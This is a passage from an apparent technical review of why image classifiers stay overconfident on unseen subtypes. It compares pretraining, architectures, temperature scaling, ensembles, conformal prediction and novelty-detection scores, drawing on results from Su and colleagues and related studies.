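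The benefit was also smaller than implied by the $1/\sqrt{n}$ curve that Su and colleagues draw through their 25 supertypes. If overconfidence were proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, four subtypes would halve it compared with one, but the ECE on unseen subtypes fell by only about a fifth.

Across the 25 supertypes, confidence may follow accuracy better when there are many seen subtypes. In the nine supertypes with at most five seen subtypes, the total calibration gap is 68% of the total accuracy gap. The share is 51% in the ten supertypes with 7 to 13 seen subtypes, and 31% in the six with 15 or more. The effect may need more than four subtypes to appear, or it may come from the larger number of pictures or from the distortion caused by grouping test pictures by their true supertype. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the number of seen subtypes from one to 27 while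 keeping the number of pictures fixed. It could use dogs, birds, clothing, reptiles and wheeled vehicles, which each have at least 27 seen subtypes.

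## Do pretrained and newer networks behave the same way?

Newer architectures trained from scratch are about as overconfident on unseen subtypes as older ones, and sometimes more so. Pretraining seems to reduce overconfidence, although the only reported measurement of how far confidence falls comes from one network on one benchmark. The difference matters because developers usually start from a pretrained network.

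### Five architectures trained from scratch

The table shows the calibration gap, in percentage points, for each architecture that Su and colleagues trained from scratch. Accuracy on seen subtypes is in brackets.

| Architecture | ImageNet-25 | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 | iNaturalist-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3 (80.7%) | 22.5 (86.8%) | 20.0 (75.7%) | 5.1 (68.6%) |
| ResNet-18 | 18.6 (90.0%) | 21.0 (90.1%) | 22.0 (84.1%) | 8.5 (75.6%) |
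| ResNet-50 | 19.2 (91.0%) | 23.1 (89.2%) | 22.1 (84.0%) | 9.0 (76.2%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 25.4 (84.1%) | 28.0 (79.8%) | 24.5 (63.2%) | 7.2 (65.4%) |
| ConvNeXt-T | 21.3 (91.3%) | 24.7 (89.4%) | 24.8 (80.9%) | 7.7 (79.5%) |

ViT-B/16, the vision transformer, has the largest gap on ImageNet-25 and Living-17. On Nonliving-26, ConvNeXt-T's gap is 0.3 points larger than the transformer's, although Su and colleagues write that the transformer's is the largest. The transformer is also the least accurate network on the seen subtypes of three benchmarks, and only AlexNet does worse on ImageNet-25. Its confidence is unreliable even on seen subtypes, with an ECE of 21.2 points on Nonliving-26 compared with 4.4 for ResNet-50. This transformer learned its tasks poorly, so its results are weak evidence about transformers in general.

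Transformers are usually trained on far more images than the 40,000 in Living-17. *Beyond Overconfidence* tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and found an ECE of 3.8 points on familiar ImageNet classes. The ranking in the table also depends on the training procedure. Su and colleagues also tried training the networks to name the seen subtypes first, then fitting a new last layer for the supertypes. This reduced the transformer's gap on Nonliving-26 from 24.5 to 19.1 points, the smallest of the five, but its gap on Living-17 was still the largest.

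ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 make a fairer comparison, because their accuracies on ImageNet-25 are within a point of each other on both seen and unseen subtypes. ConvNeXt-T, the newer design, is more overconfident on the unseen subtypes, with a mean confidence of 86.7% against 82.3% for ResNet-50. On the unseen species in iNaturalist-25, its accuracy is 6 points higher and its confidence almost 7 points higher, and the ECE is about the same. The two networks differ in training as well as architecture. Su and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T and the transformer with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because the one they used for the older networks did not work on them.

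### What pretraining changed

To test pretraining, Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, froze its layers, and trained a new last layer to classify images into the 25 supertypes of ImageNet-25. The last two rows of the table give the drop in confidence as a share of the drop in accuracy.

| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence gap | 11.2 | 14.5 |
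| Calibration gap | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Share on unseen subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Share under corruption | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The calibration gap shrank by a third, mostly because confidence followed accuracy more closely. If the share had stayed at 0.37, the slightly smaller accuracy loss would have reduced the added overconfidence by only about 1.5 points. With more seen subtypes, by contrast, the calibration gap shrank only in proportion to the accuracy gap.

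The calibration gap of 12.8 points is slightly smaller than the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap, which is 13.5 points. By the identity for underconfident bins, the pretrained network must be underconfident on seen subtypes at some confidence levels, by at least 0.35 points in total. This is small, but other pretrained networks show much more underconfidence.

The pretrained network also had fixed layers, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference between the two columns. Fixing the layers probably matters little. When Su and colleagues fixed layers in ResNet-50 networks trained only on the seen subtypes of Living-17 and Nonliving-26, the calibration gap changed by less than half a point. But they did not run that check on ImageNet-25.

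Pretraining on other pictures may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. Li and Hoiem pretrained their networks on scene photographs, and confidence on unseen subtypes still fell at most about a quarter as much as accuracy did. Their tasks were also different, so this is only weak evidence that the content of the pretraining data matters.

### Is subtype shift still a special case?

The claim that networks react to visible damage but not to new subtypes is based on the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. After pretraining, the shares are 0.52 for unseen subtypes and 0.56 for corruption. For an accuracy loss of 28 points, unseen subtypes would add about 13.5 points of overconfidence and corruption about 12.3. The difference is roughly 1 point, compared with 8 to 12 points for the network trained from scratch, depending on which reported corruption figure is right.

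The table's figure of 0.76 for corruption conflicts with the share of about 0.61 implied by the matched comparison, and the mismatch remains unexplained. If 0.76 is right, the two kinds of shift converged largely because pretraining made confidence follow accuracy *less* closely under corruption. If 0.61 is right, most of the convergence came from better behaviour on unseen subtypes.

It is also unclear whether the pretrained network's 0.56 comes from corruptions matched to the same accuracy loss. If the unexplained step that raised 0.61 to 0.76 also raised this figure, the matched share would be below 0.56, and corruption might add at least as much overconfidence as unseen subtypes.

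So the sharp contrast between new subtypes and damaged pictures may be specific to networks trained from scratch on broad labels. The practical problem remains, because the pretrained network's confidence fell only about half as much as its accuracy. But this result comes from one network on one benchmark, and the preprint gives only the network's gaps, so its level of overconfidence on unseen subtypes is unknown.

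### What had the pretrained network already seen?

ImageNet-1K has 617 classes besides the 383 seen subtypes of ImageNet-25. Some of these probably belong to the same supertypes, because ImageNet-1K has more bears and insects than Su and colleagues count as seen. The pretrained network was therefore probably trained on animals that were missing from the other network's training data. More subtypes alone would not obviously explain the result, because going from one to four seen subtypes barely changed the share of lost confidence.

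A more serious possibility is that the network had trained on some of the test pictures. The test pictures of seen subtypes come from ImageNet-1K classes, and Su and colleagues do not state whether they kept them separate from the pretraining pictures. If the two sets overlapped, accuracy and confidence on seen subtypes would both be too high, and both gaps too large. For illustration, if the overlap added 5 points to both accuracy and confidence, the true gaps would be 23.0 and 9.5 points, and the share would be 0.41 instead of 0.52, close to the 0.37 found with training from scratch.

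ImageNet-1K at least has no labels for the unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25, but ImageNet-22K does, so a network pretrained on it has already trained on those labels. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, trained on 400 million pairs from the web, which almost certainly included captioned pictures of Dalmatians.

For such a network, "unseen" can only mean that a subtype was missing from the later training on supertypes. Testing on these subtypes is still useful, since users mainly want to know whether the confidence is right. But good results on Dalmatians would not show how the network handles a species that biologists have yet to describe, or a construction vehicle invented after the pretraining data were collected.

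*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) had this problem with BioCLIP-2, a model built to identify organisms. BioCLIP-2 correctly named the species in 54.4% of the pictures, twice the score of the best general model, but it had been trained on the collection the test pictures came from. It also chose from a fixed list of names, while the general models had to produce the name themselves. The paper therefore treats the 54.4% as an optimistic upper limit.

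### Fine-tuned foundation models on BREEDS

Roschewitz and colleagues provide broader evidence that pretraining helps. They compared networks trained from scratch with fine-tuned *foundation models*, which are networks pretrained on large, general collections for reuse in many tasks. They tested both groups on Living-17, Entity-30 and six tasks with other kinds of shift. The networks trained from scratch covered six architectures, including ResNet-50, ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-T. The foundation models included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures with text, and DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from pictures without labels.

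The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated under shift on average, even when the comparison networks' confidence had been corrected with one of the strongest available methods. Greater size does not explain this. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a pretrained DINOv2 model was better calibrated than a ViT-Base with the same architecture trained from scratch. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

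These results do not show whether the fine-tuned models' confidence follows accuracy more closely. Those models were also more accurate, and a smaller loss of accuracy on unseen subtypes lowers calibration error there even if confidence responds no better than before. Separating the two effects would require the mean confidence on each set of subtypes, which Roschewitz and colleagues do not report. The foundation models' pretraining data probably also included many of the "unseen" animals and objects. Pretraining did not fully calibrate the models' confidence, since correcting it afterwards still improved calibration significantly.

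### Networks that start out underconfident

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the time were overconfident even on familiar classes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that newer networks were more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that networks such as ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are underconfident on familiar pictures. A pretrained ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly but had an ECE of 9.4 points, so its mean confidence was only about 77%.

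The paper compared these three networks with a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer, which it groups as traditional. On ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the traditional networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three recent ones. As pictures were more severely corrupted, ECE also rose for the traditional networks and fell for the recent ones.

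ECE can fall even when accuracy drops more than confidence. According to the paper, accuracy dropped more than confidence in both groups, which made the traditional networks more overconfident but cancelled part of the recent networks' underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, the two groups may hardly differ in how much more accuracy dropped than confidence. If the recent networks stayed underconfident throughout, the difference between their confidence and accuracy changed by 2.2 to 3.7 points, which is within the range for the traditional networks.

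The same cancellation could hide a failure on unseen subtypes. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet-25 became about 19 points more overconfident on them. If it had started 9.4 points underconfident, it would have ended up 9.7 points overconfident, with almost the same ECE. The calibration gap would then be close to zero, even though the network's confidence would have followed its accuracy just as poorly as it actually did.

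The hardest tests give better evidence of real progress. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to make a ResNet-50 fail, and its ECE there was slightly lower than on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy can therefore have fallen by only about 9 points more than its confidence, even though every network lost a lot of accuracy on this test.

Architecture probably doesn't explain the newer networks' good behaviour on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt-T that Su and colleagues trained from scratch was overconfident even on seen subtypes, with 95.4% confidence and 91.3% accuracy on ImageNet-25. The comparison is loose because that network is smaller and its task is easier, but *Beyond Overconfidence* supports the same conclusion. When its researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the test pictures, calibration error again rose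 along with classification error. They suspect that the good behaviour on ImageNet comes from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures.

Pretraining on more classes can't be the whole explanation either. The vision transformer in the traditional group was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, much like the recent networks, yet its calibration got worse under shift. The recent networks also differ in how they were pretrained and how overfitting was prevented, and the study did not separate these factors. None of its tests involved unseen subtypes, and all three recent networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-22K.

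### Vision-language models

No one has directly tested whether vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, stay overconfident on unseen subtypes. A direct test would measure their confidence in the correct supertype separately for seen and unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues leave the question open, and related work covers only parts of it.

CLIP can classify pictures without further training by scoring how well each picture matches each label in a list. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models used this way are not consistently better calibrated than other networks, and that their calibration depends heavily on their training data. Earlier reports of good calibration were based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's own collection. Models trained on LAION-80M, another set of captioned pictures, were significantly worse calibrated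 than standard networks.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing novelty. It adapts CLIP to some of the classes in 11 datasets, measures ECE on those classes and on new ones, and proposes a method that lowers ECE on the new ones. But each new class has its own label. The model has to predict "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", so the test does not show whether its confidence in the broad category is right.

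*CHiLS* (2023) uses broad categories, including those of BREEDS. It replaces each supertype with a list of its subtypes, has CLIP classify the image among all of them, and converts the answer back to the supertype. Accuracy improved on every dataset that came with such a list. A developer who can name the subtypes in advance may avoid some of the errors, but this doesn't help with a subtype that nobody thought to list. The reported gains are also in accuracy, so they don't show whether the model became less overconfident.

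These models often get the broad category right when they miss the fine one. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), small models named the right species for 37% to 44% of pictures and the right order for 77% to 80%. Among the hardest species, they mistook the mule deer for a close relative, which leaves the order correct, but they confused the aardvark, which has no similar-looking relatives, with a range of unrelated animals. Models may make similarly scattered errors on an unseen subtype that resembles nothing else in its supertype.

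A drop in accuracy on "unseen" categories is also hard to interpret for these models. *Fine-R1* (2026) trained a vision-language model to name fine categories and reports 91.7% accuracy on categories used in that training and 85.7% on others. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model in the same comparison, also scored lower on the second group, by about 7.6 points. The second group may be harder, in which case the 6-point drop is weak evidence that novelty lowers accuracy.

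How rare a subtype is in the training data may matter more than whether it is absent. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that the model LLaVA recognised some bird categories much better than others. After fine-tuning on data that represented every category equally, it did well on all of them, which suggests that the weak categories had been scarce in its original training data, not inherently difficult.

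*TerraIncognita* (2025) comes closest to testing new subtypes. It tests whether vision-language models can identify the order, family, genus and species of organisms in pictures. Some of the species are known, and others are novel ones that experts have labelled only to order or family. For a novel species, the correct response is to name the order and answer "Unknown" for the species. This removes much of the doubt about whether a model saw the species named in pretraining, because a web caption is unlikely to name a species that experts have not. However, the benchmark scores whether a model declines to answer, not whether its confidence in the order matches its accuracy.

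## Does recalibrating on seen subtypes fix the problem?

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's confidences without retraining it. An adjustment fitted on pictures of seen subtypes also lowers overconfidence on unseen ones, but much of that overconfidence remains. Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers it further but takes more computation.

### Temperature and vector scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same positive number, the *temperature* $T$, before the softmax:

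$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} e^{z_k/T}}$$

In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and bear, the 84% confidence in "dog" drops to 79% at a temperature of 1.2 and to 63% at a temperature of 2. Very high temperatures push every probability towards $1/J$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and the accuracy do not change.

Guo and colleagues, who introduced this use of temperature, choose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out pictures. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search involves a single number and takes a fraction of a second. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the best temperature achieves:

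$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_{ij}\, z_{ij}$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct label $y_i$, and the right side is what that average would be if the network's probabilities were right. When a network often gives a wrong label the highest logit, the left side is low, and the temperature has to rise, spreading out the probabilities, until the right side is equally low. The best temperature therefore depends on how often the network is right on the pictures used for fitting.

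Guo and colleagues assume that the pictures used for recalibration come from the same distribution as the test pictures. Under that condition the method works very well, lowering the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Unseen subtypes break the assumption, because the network is right less often on them.

*Vector scaling* gives each supertype its own multiplier and offset, so the new logit is $w_j z_j + b_j$. It can correct "fungus" more than "dog", and can change the network's answer. Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which makes vector scaling almost the same as a single temperature.

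### What remains on unseen subtypes

Su and colleagues fitted both corrections on held-out pictures of seen subtypes, then applied them to pictures of unseen subtypes. The table shows ECE in points (seen → unseen) for ResNet-50. The last column is the calibration gap remaining after temperature scaling, divided by the accuracy gap.

| Benchmark | No correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Remaining gap as a share of accuracy gap |
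|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 1.4 → 17.8 | 1.0 → 16.6 | 54% |
| Living-17 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 2.2 → 19.6 | 3.7 → 25.3 | 54% |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 1.6 → 18.7 | 3.4 → 25.0 | 44% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 1.4 → 8.3 | 4.8 → 12.5 | 55% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on unseen subtypes on every dataset, by 18% on ImageNet-25 and by 57% on iNaturalist-25. Most of the iNaturalist-25 improvement came from removing overconfidence that the network also showed on seen species. The calibration gap, which is the extra calibration error on unseen species, fell only from 9.0 to 6.9 points. The remaining 6.9 points are 55% of the accuracy gap, about the same share as on ImageNet-25 and Living-17.

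The gap narrows somewhat, because a temperature above 1 lowers moderate confidences more than extreme ones. The temperature of 1.2 that Su and colleagues fitted on ImageNet-25 lowers the 84% in the example above by about 5 points, but a confidence of 99.9% by less than one. Near-certain predictions are more common on seen subtypes, so confidence falls further on unseen ones. On ImageNet-25, mean confidence on unseen subtypes fell from 82.3% to about 78.5%, still far above the accuracy of 60.7%.

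The other architectures show the same pattern. Temperature scaling narrowed the calibration gap in all 20 combinations of network and benchmark (CIFAR-100 was not included), but did not close it in any of them. The remaining gap ranged from 3.3 points for AlexNet on iNaturalist-25 to 19.4 points for the vision transformer on Living-17, mainly because the accuracy gap also varied. As a share of the accuracy gap, the calibration gap was 56% to 79% before temperature scaling and 44% to 60% after.

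Vector scaling left a larger gap than temperature scaling for all five networks on the two BREEDS tasks and iNaturalist-25, but a smaller gap for three of the five on ImageNet-25. Su and colleagues suggest that vector scaling overfits the seen subtypes, and write that it improves calibration on them the most. Their ResNet-50 results show vector scaling improving calibration on seen subtypes the most only on ImageNet-25, which is also the only benchmark where it transfers better than temperature scaling.

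On the other three benchmarks, vector scaling did worse than a single temperature even on new pictures of *seen* subtypes. It may have overfit the calibration pictures, or its search may have stopped too early. An early stop is plausible because the results lie between those of no correction and those of temperature scaling in every case. Vector scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so a complete search must fit the calibration pictures at least as well as temperature scaling does. Comparing the two fits on those pictures would show which explanation is right.

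### Why one temperature cannot serve both groups

Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature directly on the unseen test pictures, using their labels, which a developer could not do in practice. The best temperature was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 when fitted on seen subtypes, and it lowered the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. Overfitting is not a concern, since the fit chooses one number from thousands of pictures. Most of the overconfidence is therefore an error of scale that the right temperature could correct.

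The same temperature raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10 points by making the network underconfident there. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{ECE}_S \ge \text{acc}_S - \text{conf}_S, \qquad \text{ECE}_U \ge \text{conf}_U - \text{acc}_U$$

and adding the two gives

$$\text{ECE}_S + \text{ECE}_U \ge \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}}$$

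Changing the temperature does not change the accuracy gap between seen and unseen subtypes, so the calibration errors on both can reach zero on ImageNet-25 only if the confidence gap widens from 11.2 points to 30.3. Raising the temperature widens the confidence gap at first, but very high temperatures close it again because all confidences approach 1/25. The two errors add up to 19.2 points when the temperature is fitted on seen subtypes, and typically to 12 to 15 points when it is fitted on unseen ones. Much of the improvement on unseen subtypes is therefore offset by a larger error on seen ones.

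The underlying problem is that temperature scaling computes confidence from the logits alone. If a poodle and a Dalmatian produce the same logits, they get the same confidence at any temperature, even if the network is right about 90% of such poodles and 60% of such Dalmatians.

A developer who knows what share of pictures will show unseen subtypes can fit a temperature to that mix of seen and unseen subtypes. If one picture in five showed an unseen subtype, the ResNet-50's overall accuracy on ImageNet-25 would be about 85%, and a suitable temperature would bring its mean confidence close to that. Confidence would still be too high on the unseen subtypes and too low on the seen ones. Applying a higher temperature only to unseen subtypes would avoid this, but the system would first have to detect which pictures show them.

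Even the temperature fitted on unseen subtypes does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two supertypes, it cannot change how pictures rank by confidence. Su and colleagues argue that it never can, but with more than two supertypes the ranking can change. For example, a picture with probabilities of 63%, 18.5% and 18.5% initially has higher confidence than one with 51%, 49% and almost 0%, but at a temperature of 2 their confidences become 48% and 50%. The fitting procedure is not designed to produce such reversals.

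### A validation set with some novelty in it

Li and Hoiem had already found that a temperature fitted on seen subtypes is too low for unseen ones. Raising it above the fitted value generally improved the negative log-likelihood on unseen subtypes and did little harm on seen ones. The worsening of about 10 points that Su and colleagues report is consistent with this, because it comes from raising the temperature all the way to the best value for unseen subtypes. A moderate increase may be a reasonable compromise.

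Li and Hoiem advise developers to choose the temperature using a small validation set that they collect and sample differently from the training data. Su and colleagues' calibration images lack this variety because they show exactly the subtypes the network trained on. Developers could avoid collecting new images by leaving one breed per supertype out of training, fitting the temperature on those breeds, and then retraining on all breeds. Neither group tested this, and the temperature might not carry over to a network trained on more breeds.

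Li and Hoiem also tried giving each picture its own temperature,

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x),$$

where a separate detector supplies a novelty score between 0 and 1. The search usually set $T_1$ to zero, which reduces the method to ordinary temperature scaling. They suspect that the validation pictures contained too little novelty to reveal any benefit. When they tuned the method on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar faces, it reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature tuned on the same mix. The formula can therefore work, but fitting it takes examples of the novelty it is meant to handle.

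### Averaging several networks

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks. Li and Hoiem trained ten networks on the same pictures, with different random starting values in the last layer and different random choices during training. When the networks disagree, the average is less confident than its members. The table shows ECE in points (seen → unseen subtypes).

| Task | One network | One network with temperature scaling | Ten networks | Ten networks with temperature scaling |
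|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1.0 → 7.8 | 0.4 → 6.0 | 0.2 → 5.5 | 0.2 → 4.2 |
| Animal group | 4.8 → 18.7 | 1.2 → 11.8 | 2.2 → 13.8 | 2.4 → 8.0 |
| Male or female | 1.3 → 10.9 | 0.4 → 8.7 | 0.3 → 9.3 | 0.9 → 7.7 |

The calibrated ensemble had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on unseen subtypes in all three tasks. On the animal task, it reduced the original ECE by more than half, a drop of almost 11 points. Better accuracy explains little of this drop, because the share of wrong answers on unseen animals fell by less than 2 points. On faces, the ensemble did not improve accuracy on unseen ages, and the ECE fell by only about 3 points.

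Even the calibrated ensemble was 4 to 7 points worse calibrated on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. The ensemble figures come from one ensemble per task, while the single-network figures average ten runs.

Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one. Li and Hoiem tried to avoid the extra computation with *distillation*, which trains a single network to match the ensemble's probabilities. One version also trained the network to match the ensemble on extra unlabelled pictures related to the task. Neither version consistently beat plain temperature scaling, which needs no extra training.

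Su and colleagues did not test ensembles, so it is unknown how much an ensemble would narrow the calibration gap they found. The best evidence on BREEDS comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who combined random groups of three networks from their collection. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers used. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

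Li and Hoiem got nearly identical results whether they scaled each network before averaging or scaled the average. Roschewitz and colleagues, however, found that scaling first gives better calibration under shift, while scaling afterwards tends to give better calibration on familiar data. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks makes the result slightly underconfident on familiar pictures, which a temperature fitted afterwards corrects. Li and Hoiem's ten networks shared an architecture and a pretrained starting point, so their predictions probably differed less, which would make the order less important.

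### Training for caution and calibrating on unrelated pictures

Developers can also discourage high confidence during training. Roschewitz and colleagues compared several ways to do this, and a combination of two worked best. *Label smoothing* replaces the target of 100% for the correct label with a slightly lower one:

$$\tilde{y} = (1 - \lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{J}$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.05$ and the 17 supertypes of Living-17, the target probability is 95.3% for the correct supertype and 0.3% for each of the others. *Entropy regularisation* adds a term to the training objective that rewards more evenly spread probabilities.

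Before recalibration, networks trained with the combination had half the ECE of networks trained the ordinary way on both Living-17 and Entity-30, with similar accuracy. Neither technique did as well alone. After recalibration, however, no training method consistently beat the ordinary one. The combination is therefore mainly useful to developers who want to skip recalibration.

Their most effective correction for single networks added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten familiar pictures. They assigned each texture equal probabilities for all labels, then fitted the temperature on the combined set. The fit now penalizes confident predictions on textures, such as "bear", which pushes the temperature up.

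Plain temperature scaling with textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the two with unseen subtypes. It did at least as well as a more elaborate method that sets a separate temperature for each picture. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to how far a picture's features are from those of familiar pictures, had little effect on Living-17 and Entity-30. That fits Su and colleagues' finding that unseen subtypes did not look unusual in their networks' features.

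With a single temperature, the textures can affect the result only by changing that temperature. The inequality above still applies, and Roschewitz and colleagues observed the trade-off on Living-17 and Entity-30, where lower error on unseen subtypes often came with higher error on seen ones. There is no reason the temperature that suits a photograph of a texture should also suit one of a Dalmatian, so the improvement depends on the textures happening to change the temperature by about the right amount. The best number of textures varied by dataset. Roschewitz and colleagues chose a tenth after comparing results that included the shifted data, which a developer would not have in advance.

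For ensembles, they recommend leaving the textures out. Adding them often worsened calibration on familiar data, and on three medical tasks it worsened calibration under shift as well. Averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence, so also raising each member's temperature may lower it too far.

### Reweighting and sets of answers

When the mix of subtypes changes, developers can reweight the calibration pictures to match. As with training pictures, reweighting cannot help with a breed that has no pictures to reweight. Su and colleagues rule it out for this reason, although they did not test it.

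Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, combine reweighting with *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one label with a confidence. A basic version for 95% coverage works like this:

1. Give each calibration picture a score, such as one minus the probability of its correct label.
2. Find the threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed.
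3. For a new picture, return every label whose score is within the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 10%. For the picture with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the set is "dog or cat". When new pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

This guarantee is an average over all pictures, so it can hide failures on unseen subtypes. In an invented example, 80% of pictures show seen subtypes, and the sets contain the right answer for 99% of those pictures but only 70% of the rest. Overall coverage would still be about 93%.

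Wang and colleagues address a change in the mix of known groups, which they call domains. They define the test data as

$$P_{\text{test}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of pictures in group $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is that group's unknown share. A second classifier estimates the shares, and the method gives more weight to calibration scores from the groups it considers likely. They prove that coverage holds if this second classifier's estimates are accurate enough on average. They tested the method on ImageNet pictures in 26 groups, with three classes in each, and varied the mix 100 times. Standard conformal prediction fell short of 95% coverage in some of the mixes, and their method reached it in all of them.

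However, all 26 groups were in the calibration data, and the formula has no term for a group that was not. For a Dalmatian, the second classifier has to divide its weight among the 26 groups, so the threshold reflects how the network performs on seen breeds. A version without group labels has the same limitation. It gives more weight to the calibration pictures most like the new one, but those also show seen subtypes. Coverage might still hold if the new breed were no harder to classify than similar seen breeds, but the proof does not guarantee this.

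Setting the threshold for the hardest familiar group would be more cautious, but Wang and colleagues found that this produces much larger sets than necessary. It may still not be cautious enough for unseen subtypes. On ImageNet-25, the supertype with the lowest accuracy on seen subtypes was "fungus", at 70.9%. The ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen subtypes was below 70.9% for 16 of the 25 supertypes.

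*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage failed when the test pictures came from a different domain, as can happen when a classifier moves to another clinic. It also reports that coverage is not guaranteed for individual subsets of classes, even without such a change. It recommends recalibrating on a new, representative set of labelled pictures. For unseen subtypes, this requires finding and labelling examples first.

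## Can a system tell that a subtype is new?

Standard novelty scores only weakly distinguish unseen subtypes from familiar ones. A reliable detector would let a system apply a higher temperature only to images of unseen subtypes, or send those images to a person.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reject-or-classify. The developer computes a novelty score for each image in a set of familiar validation images and picks a threshold that 95% of them stay below. The system classifies images that score below the threshold and rejects those above it without classifying them. It therefore rejects about 5% of familiar images even if nothing new ever appears.

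### Three novelty scores

Su and colleagues tested three scores that need no retraining. The simplest, *maximum softmax probability*, is the confidence the network already outputs. They treated lower confidence as a sign of a more novel image.

The *energy score* uses the logits before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{z_j}$$

Higher energy indicates more novelty. The earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and bear give a confidence of 84% and an energy of −4.2. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the confidence at 84%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but would lower the energy to −14.2. The energy score therefore reflects the overall strength of the evidence, which could help if, as Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize, new objects mainly lower the top logit.

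The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features that feed the last layer. For an image with feature vector $h$, it measures the distance to the nearest class centre:

$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary around these averages. A distance of 5 units from the average counts for much more if a feature usually varies by 1 unit than if it usually varies by 10. Su and colleagues included this score because it could flag an unusual image even when the network is confident in its answer.

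### How well they separate seen from unseen

The AUROC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a score puts two random images in the right order:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_U) > s(x_S)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\bigl(s(x_U) = s(x_S)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the novelty score, and $x_U$ and $x_S$ are random images of an unseen and a seen subtype, respectively. If two unseen images score 5 and 2, and two seen images score 3 and 1, the unseen image scores higher in three of the four possible unseen-seen pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of unseen images correctly flagged against the share of seen images falsely flagged as the threshold varies.

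The table shows the results for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The last two columns include only images that the network classified correctly.

| Benchmark | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Softmax, correct only | Energy, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.453 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| Living-17 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.456 | 0.701 | 0.680 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.463 | 0.714 | 0.702 |
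| iNaturalist-25 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.473 | 0.538 | 0.545 |

The extra information in the energy score did not help. The energy score beat the softmax score in only four of the 20 combinations of architecture and benchmark, by at most 0.006. No architecture did much better than ResNet-50, and the highest softmax AUROC was 0.747.

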